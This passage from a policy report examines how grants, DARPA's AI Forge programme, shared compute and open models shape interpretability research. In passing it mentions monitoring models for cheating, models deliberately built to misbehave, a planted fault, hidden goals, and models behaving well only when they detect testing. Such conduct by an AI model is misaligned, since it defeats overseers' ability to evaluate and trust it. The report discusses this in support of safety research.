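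A company that does research for the military learns things it can use in civilian products, gets help with the fixed costs of a laboratory, and may hope to sell the finished equipment to the government. The closest equivalent for interpretability would be a defence ministry that paid developers to make their models easier to inspect and then bought the models, which is roughly what the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends. A grant to a university gives a developer no such contracts.

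### When the money goes into salaries

Even a grant that does not displace other funding may buy less additional research than its size suggests, because some of the money may go to raising salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of scientists cannot grow quickly. When the American government spent more on research, particularly for defence, the salaries of physicists and aeronautical engineers rose. He estimated that the usual calculations, which ignore this, overstate the effects of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent.

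In an invented example, 100 interpretability researchers cost $400,000 each a year, or $40 million in total. A funder adds $20 million, hoping to hire 50 more. If competition for staff raises the cost of each researcher by 20 per cent to $480,000, the combined $60 million employs only 125. The funder gets 25 more researchers instead of 50, and $8 million of the new money goes to raises for the original 100.

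The raises can also crowd out private research without anyone deciding to cut it. A developer with a fixed budget of $20 million could employ 50 of these researchers at the old cost but only about 42 at the new one, though its recorded spending would be the same.

Goolsbee's problem fits interpretability better than the results on defence contracts do, because few people have much experience studying the internals of large models. Resolution pays well above what academics and non-profit staff normally earn, so it may draw some of its staff from groups already doing alignment research. They might well do more at Resolution, with better computing and colleagues, but the gain is only what they do beyond what they would have done where they were.

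Government grants on the British scale are less likely to start a bidding war. If the ELLIS grant were for £1 million, the top of the usual range, it would come to £100,000 (about $134,000) per researcher per year, including computing and overheads. That would tempt few of the people Anthropic wants to hire. The grant would mostly pay people who were never going to work for a developer, so it is more likely to add research, though perhaps by less experienced researchers.

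The supply of researchers can also grow quickly. Interpretability has drawn people from physics, neuroscience and mathematics, and an outsider can start with a small open model and free software. Goolsbee's estimate comes from professions that take many years to enter, so the effect on pay in interpretability could fade sooner. Part of a $737,000 grant paid for Geiger's course materials and mentoring, and a funder worried about bidding up salaries could reasonably pay for more work of that kind.

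## Whether grants and public compute change what gets studied

A grant that moved researchers to questions developers neglect could be worthwhile even if it didn't increase the total amount of interpretability research. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) notes that the NIH and most other funders have long expected scientists to adjust their plans when funding is offered for a particular subject. Until recently, nobody knew how often scientists did so, or what it cost to persuade them.

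### The price of a new subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated that cost from NIH calls for research on particular subjects. He compared how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, how much money the NIH had set aside for it, and whether the scientist applied. In a simplified form, a scientist applies when:

p × G > K(d)

Here p is the chance of winning, G is what the grant is worth to the scientist, and K(d) is what the scientist gives up by moving a distance d from their current subject. A bigger budget raises G but also attracts rivals, which lowers p, so doubling the budget less than doubles the grant's appeal. Myers's model allows for this competition.

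In a working paper, Myers estimated that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). This implies usual funding of about $333,000 a year. The published paper's abstract omits the figures but still concludes that even a small change of direction takes substantial funding. According to the American Economic Association, scientists were much more likely to respond to a funding call that closely matched their existing work.

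Steering research can still be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost. In the working paper he had called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar", so the case for steering is slightly stronger in the later version.

Changing direction is probably easier in interpretability than in biology. A biologist may need new animals, equipment and permits, while someone who studies language models can often download another model and reuse most of their code. Hundreds of researchers took up SAEs within about two years, mostly without a government call for proposals on them. This suggests that a good free tool may draw researchers to a topic for less money than a targeted grant. Myers's main result probably still applies in a weaker form, though, and most people who answer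 a call for interpretability proposals will already work on interpretability or something close to it.

### Grants that tolerate failure

The terms of a grant may matter as much as its subject. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI chose people rather than projects, tolerated early failure and let its investigators change direction. The NIH usually reviewed a defined project after a few years and was much less forgiving if the project had not worked.

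HHMI picks excellent scientists, so simply comparing its investigators with other scientists would mostly have measured how well it chooses them. The economists therefore compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance that HHMI would have chosen them, and gave more weight to plausible choices. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

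HHMI support raised the number of papers investigators published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before their appointment. One would expect both increases if they were taking bigger risks. The subjects of their papers also changed, in ways that Azoulay and colleagues interpret as a move into new lines of inquiry.

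Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". The study cannot prove that this belief made the difference, because HHMI also provided generous money and considerable prestige, and it may have chosen researchers whose promise did not show in their records. In a survey of American professors about hypothetical grants, longer grants made those with tenure only slightly more willing to take risks and made no such difference to those without tenure. HHMI's results may therefore depend on whom it selects as well as on how it treats them.

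For interpretability, these findings support long grants to individuals if the aim is a new theory of how networks work. They are less relevant if the funder wants a particular tool within a year, which is closer to the aim of the newest American programme.

### AI Forge

In July 2025, the White House called for a research programme on interpretability, control of AI systems, and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) in its AI Action Plan. The defence research agency DARPA and the NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, works on it with them.

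In *AI Forge*, DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect some problems in military and intelligence work because these "lack immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge (2026), the programme's manager, writes more bluntly in the slides *Frontier AI for National Security* that "the market will not solve this organically". Neither document gives figures for what companies spend on these problems.

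DARPA's guide for applicants sets out 15 research challenges, five of them under interpretability:

1. **Causal interpretability.** Researchers should find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. A method that only reports that a certain feature mattered is not enough.
2. **Failures after many steps.** When a system goes wrong late in a long task, researchers should trace the cause without access to the model's internals, and keep records good enough to assign responsibility.
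3. **Automated interpretability.** Software should produce explanations suited to different users, for text, images, sound and other sensor data. It must also check them, because a fluent but false explanation could make people trust a system too much.
4. **Interpretability of agents.** An operator should be able to trace how a system that acts on its own forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
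5. **AI for scientific discovery.** Researchers should find ways to judge scientific work by AI systems that know more than the human experts do.

The second challenge rules out model internals and the fifth is mainly about evaluating results, so only three of the five clearly involve interpretability in the usual sense of looking inside a model. Counting everything AI Forge spends under this heading as interpretability money would overstate how much goes to that work.

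DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or higher for projects of up to a year. The agency expects to make several each year. The first call capped awards at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that a contractor runs for the programme. That cap included salaries and overheads but apparently not cloud computing, which applicants had to estimate separately.

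Each university could submit one proposal, on one challenge. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the applications, and a governing council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day" and which of those to fund. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Foreign researchers need approval to take other roles, which is a significant burden in a field that depends heavily on students from abroad.

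No AI Forge award had been announced by the autumn. In late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first call had closed by then and that the dates of the next were still to come. In late October, DARPA's programme page still described the forum in the future tense and named no winner. Contracts may have been under negotiation, so this isn't evidence of failure, but AI Forge had not yet visibly changed what anyone studied.

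The nearly 130 responses to DARPA's request for information show that many universities would like to be considered for a grant. DARPA says they show an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme, but a response was at most eight pages long and committed nobody to anything. DARPA also asked each university to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest, and publishing those rankings would reveal more than the number of responses does.

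MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* calls AI Forge a $40 million initiative. If all of that money went to awards at the first call's cap, it would pay for 26 projects. Eight or nine of them would be on interpretability if the three areas received equal shares. The announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, does not give the number of years the $40 million covers.

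The terms are badly suited to finding new ideas, judging by Azoulay's evidence. DARPA wants "high-risk, high-reward" projects, but each team must demonstrate its results to the governing council after 12 months, so a sensible applicant would propose extending something that already partly works. Unsuccessful universities can revise their ideas and try again, though, with calls expected about every six months, and a lot can change in this field in a year. A series of short grants could suit engineering problems well, but a doctoral student who needs four or five years of support could not rely on it.

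Myers's results suggest another limit. The challenges are so broad that most interpretability researchers could describe their current work as an answer to one of them. That makes the programme easy to join, but some of the money will surely fund work that researchers were already doing.

### Overlap with what developers already study

If developers neglect these problems because solving them is unprofitable, they should publish little research on them. The table compares the problems with developers' published research. The last column is a judgement about the subject of the research, since developers' budgets are secret.

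| AI Forge challenge | Related work by developers | What AI Forge adds | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Anthropic's attribution graphs, and its test of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does when it cannot recognise a test | Predictions that an operator could rely on in a crisis | Large |
| Failures after many steps | Developers search logs of their own agents for faults, but can also look inside the model | Methods for someone without access, and records that would stand up in an inquiry | Partial |
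| Automated interpretability | Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, and language models that label features | Explanations for particular users, and data from other sensors | Large |
| Interpretability of agents | OpenAI's use of one model to read another's reasoning for signs of cheating | An account of the whole system, including tools and memory | Partial |
| AI for scientific discovery | OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research | Other sciences, such as chemistry and space science | Large |

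PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how closely developers' work and government research goals can overlap. It uses a language model to grade the agents' attempts and includes a separate test of whether that grader is reliable. In its fifth challenge, DARPA asks for automated judges and ways to test their reliability.

Developers have also asked outsiders to do much of this research. In January 2025, Anthropic published a list of safety research it would like to see, which included understanding what models are thinking, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI Forge covers nearly the same three areas. Google DeepMind's list of open problems for users of Gemma Scope 2 includes some of the same topics.

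DARPA's claim is too strong about which subjects get studied, since a company that sells AI agents to banks wants to know why an agent failed, just as an army does. The claim is more convincing about the standard of proof. A bank can accept a tool that is usually right and insure itself against the errors, while an officer who has to certify a weapon may need evidence that no commercial customer would pay for.

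The second challenge is the most likely to produce research that would not otherwise happen. A developer has its model's internals, so it has less need of a method that works without them. It also has little reason to perfect a record that could show an accident was its fault. Military buyers, insurers and accident investigators usually don't have access to the internals, so they would benefit from such a method.

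DARPA wants to reduce the risk of working on these problems until there are "viable pathways" for developers to invest in them. The aim is reasonable, and the evidence on NIH grants and drug company patents shows that public research can have this effect. The programme should therefore be judged partly on whether companies spend more afterwards, though outsiders would have no way to tell.

### Who chose the challenges and who gets the results

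The way the list was made helps explain the overlap. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies agreed on the challenges with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and with other officials. NSF describes the result as a consensus. The companies also keep a role. A diagram in Marge's slides shows them as a scientific advisory board, and the items beside them include project selection, the challenges, computing and credits for using their models.

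Developers are worth involving, partly because they know which problems are already solved. An academic who had never seen a large model in use might waste a year on a problem that a company had already fixed. Developers can also contribute things the NSF could not easily buy. The governing council, which DARPA and the NSF lead, makes the final choice of projects.

The risk is that public money will fund work the companies want someone else to do. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them "leverage the brainpower" of university researchers, gain credibility in national security, and help design how future AI systems are verified. Eight sellers of AI systems would probably not agree on a challenge to test whether sellers' safety claims are true, though nothing published shows that a company has blocked one. The website lists the participating agencies and universities but not the companies,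 so outsiders cannot see who is advising on what.

Model credits may also give researchers too little access for some interpretability work. A credit normally lets a researcher send questions to a model and read the answers, as any paying customer can. Three of the five interpretability challenges require, or would greatly benefit from, reading and changing activations. GovSignals says the first call supports cloud computing and model credits, but doesn't mention access to the internals of closed models. Unless companies offer more, teams that want to look inside a model will have to use an open one, as they would have without AI Forge.

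The rules on sharing results have become clearer. In June, DARPA said it intended intellectual property to be "shared among AI Forge forum participants", preferably under an open-source licence, and told universities that objected not to respond. Results shared only within the forum would be a club good. They would reach well over a hundred universities and probably all the big American developers, but not foreign researchers, customers or most start-ups.

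Letting only developers use the results of government-funded research could waste much of its benefit. In the invented example used throughout this report, 16 units of research are worth about $338 million to the four developers and $203 million to the public. If the government paid $160 million for all 16 and only developers could use the results, the net benefit would fall from $381 million to $178 million. In practice, the public would recover part of the loss through improved products.

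By August the terms were more open. GovSignals says that projects should use a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Alternatives need the government's approval. Software released on those terms would be close to a public good. Members may still get it first, since Marge lists "early software releases" among the things that pass between the forum and the companies. A head start of a few weeks would do little harm, and might be a fair exchange for the computing that companies provide. A licence also cannot make a team write clear instructions or keep its code working, which outsiders often need most.

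### Computing and access to large models

Public money can also change research by making a new kind of experiment possible, without setting the research question. Marge argues that universities have a broader focus than companies but much less computing power. If so, giving universities more computing power may widen the range of research more than another list of priorities would.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, Bau's facility for running other researchers' experiments on large models, is the clearest case in interpretability. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, the project's free software. Several people can share one copy of a model because each request applies its own changes without altering the model's weights.

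The saving is large for the biggest open models. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, which the facility has offered to researchers, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill more than ten chips. Renting two standard eight-chip machines would cost $48 an hour at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, or about $420,000 a year. A one-minute experiment uses 80 cents' worth of that time. Few academics could justify renting the machines for themselves, but many could make good use of a few minutes on shared ones.

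In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, Alexander Loftus and colleagues describe the system they built. They surveyed machine-learning papers and found a growing gap between the largest models and the models whose internals researchers study. This is useful evidence of a problem before the facility opened, but it cannot show that the facility has closed the gap. The researchers were also offering their own system as a solution to the problem they reported.

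Researchers also have good reasons to use small models. Experiments run faster, mistakes waste less computing time, and Google has already published SAEs for every layer of Gemma. A student who wants to know how networks store concepts may learn as much from a model with 2 billion parameters as from one with 405 billion. The facility will therefore change research most where size matters, such as in studies of long plans or deception, which small models are too weak to attempt. A fair test would track which models its users studied before and after they gained access, and compare any change with that among similar researchers who never applied. Murray and colleagues made a similar comparison for research on laboratory mice.

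The NAIRR pilot, the US national program for sharing computing, made its first 35 awards in May 2024. Some concerned the safety and security of language models, but the pilot serves every science that uses AI, from medicine to farming. Its project list is public, so someone could count the allocations that went to interpretability, though only from titles and short summaries. The count would also include projects whose researchers could have found computing elsewhere.

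A newer NSF scheme for state and regional AI Infrastructure Hubs will pay for coordination, training and course development, but not for new computing. According to CU Boulder's *NSF State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, the states, universities, donors and companies that form each hub must pay for all new computing themselves. Training people may help interpretability more than buying chips would, since one student with a small model can do a lot, but the scheme will not give universities access to a trillion-parameter model unless someone else pays.

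The largest relevant award went to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In August 2025, the NSF promised it $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA promised $77 million to build open models for science. The total of $152 million is about 17 times the NSF's $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric. Very little of the Ai2 money is specifically for interpretability, but it could matter more to the field than many interpretability grants.

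Ai2 has released the weights of its OLMo models along with the training text, the code and copies of the model saved at many points during training. Researchers can find features in Gemma or Llama, but they have no complete record of the text that produced them. OLMo also lets them look for the point in training at which a feature appeared and examine the text the model had been trained on by then. EleutherAI's Pythia models allowed such studies earlier, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters.

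No frontier developer offers outsiders this for its best model, so the award pays for something the market does not supply. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to contribute, because people who train and study open models tend to buy its chips. It is still unclear whether Ai2 can keep up. If its models fall too far behind, researchers will be using them to study how an outdated system learned.

### What universities and companies study

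Who pays matters mainly if companies and universities study different things or use different models. The best-known comparison, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. In 2021, the average company model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. These figures describe who trains models, and academics can still study the open ones that companies train.

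*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and considers how strongly each company's interests favour each approach. It names three that were likely to progress slowly without outside money: multi-agent safety, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

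Mechanistic interpretability was not among the three areas that companies were expected to neglect. This is some of the best evidence against treating it as a neglected subject, because it was compared with other safety research that a government might fund instead. But predictions of what companies will neglect can soon prove wrong. Model organisms were one of the three areas, and Anthropic has since published several studies of them, including the one in which teams searched a model for a planted fault. A government that had rushed to fund such studies in 2024 might have ended up supporting work in the same area as the company.

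*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a later and larger study by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, had similar findings. It compared research from five companies with research from six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research had shifted toward alignment and testing models before release, and away from problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. Companies can study those problems most easily because they have records of how customers use their products, but the results could embarrass them.

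For interpretability, this suggests dividing the work by research question more than by which tool is popular. Outsiders could add most by studying what a model's internals reveal about harm to users, or by testing whether a developer's published safety evidence is sound. Both require access more than money. Neither count separates interpretability papers by topic and model size, or compares publicly funded papers with the rest, so neither shows whether grants have moved academics towards these questions. The field also changed considerably after March 2025, as agents became much more capable and companies began using interpretability tools to check models before release.

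### Public AI money with other aims

A larger public budget for AI may include nothing for interpretability. The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy (DOE), uses AI to speed up research in energy, physics, medicine and other fields. In July 2026, the White House announced commitments from several agencies in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Skinner, of the American non-profit SSTI, reports that the Department of War alone expected to commit over $1.3 billion in the 2027 financial year.

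The DOE made the first 278 awards in July. UW–Madison (2026) says that its five are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each, last nine months and cover subjects such as nuclear energy and the recovery of copper and other minerals. In the autumn, the DOE added 12 larger projects that share $159 million over three years, or about $4.4 million a year each. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* describes some of them, including simulations of quarks and a system to control particle accelerators. It puts the department's spending in the programme's first year at $434 million, nearly 11 times the total for AI Forge.

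| Programme | Public money | What has happened | What is still only a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9M | Researchers can experiment on very large open models | A general move to studying larger models |
| NAIRR pilot | Mostly computing | Projects have received computing since 2024 | Any shift towards interpretability |
| Ai2's open models | $75M, plus $77M from NVIDIA | Ai2 had already released models with their training data | That the new models will stay close to the frontier |
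| AI Forge | $40M | Agencies and companies agreed 15 challenges; the first call closed | New research, access and open software |
| Genesis Mission | $434M from the DOE in its first year | The DOE has awarded nearly 300 grants | Faster discovery in other sciences |

These aims are respectable, and a cure for a childhood cancer may well be worth more than a better transcoder. But people who want governments to pay for interpretability can't assume it will get a fixed share of government AI spending. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reports that the administration wants to make Genesis the central hub for AI-driven research, and to change how the government funds science rather than just spend more. If the budget isn't growing much, interpretability has to compete with the projects chosen for the hub.

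Genesis may also draw researchers away from interpretability. UW–Madison reports that the call for its first grants brought the largest response in the department's history. Many applicants were presumably physicists and chemists who wanted to add AI to their existing work, the kind of small, easy change of direction that Myers would predict. Others were presumably AI researchers who could have worked on interpretability instead. A young professor choosing between a three-year project on particle accelerators and a one-year project on causal interpretability has a good reason to choose the longer one.

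Some interpretability research could fit into Genesis by becoming a tool for science. One of the Wisconsin projects studies how large models learn from data across several areas of physics, and aims to find connections that people have missed. A secondary aim of DARPA's first interpretability challenge is to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. Methods developed for that purpose might also help check a chatbot for hidden goals. But researchers would choose their models, data and measures of success to suit physics, and a method that is very good at finding new patterns in particle collisions can be useless for identifying a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.
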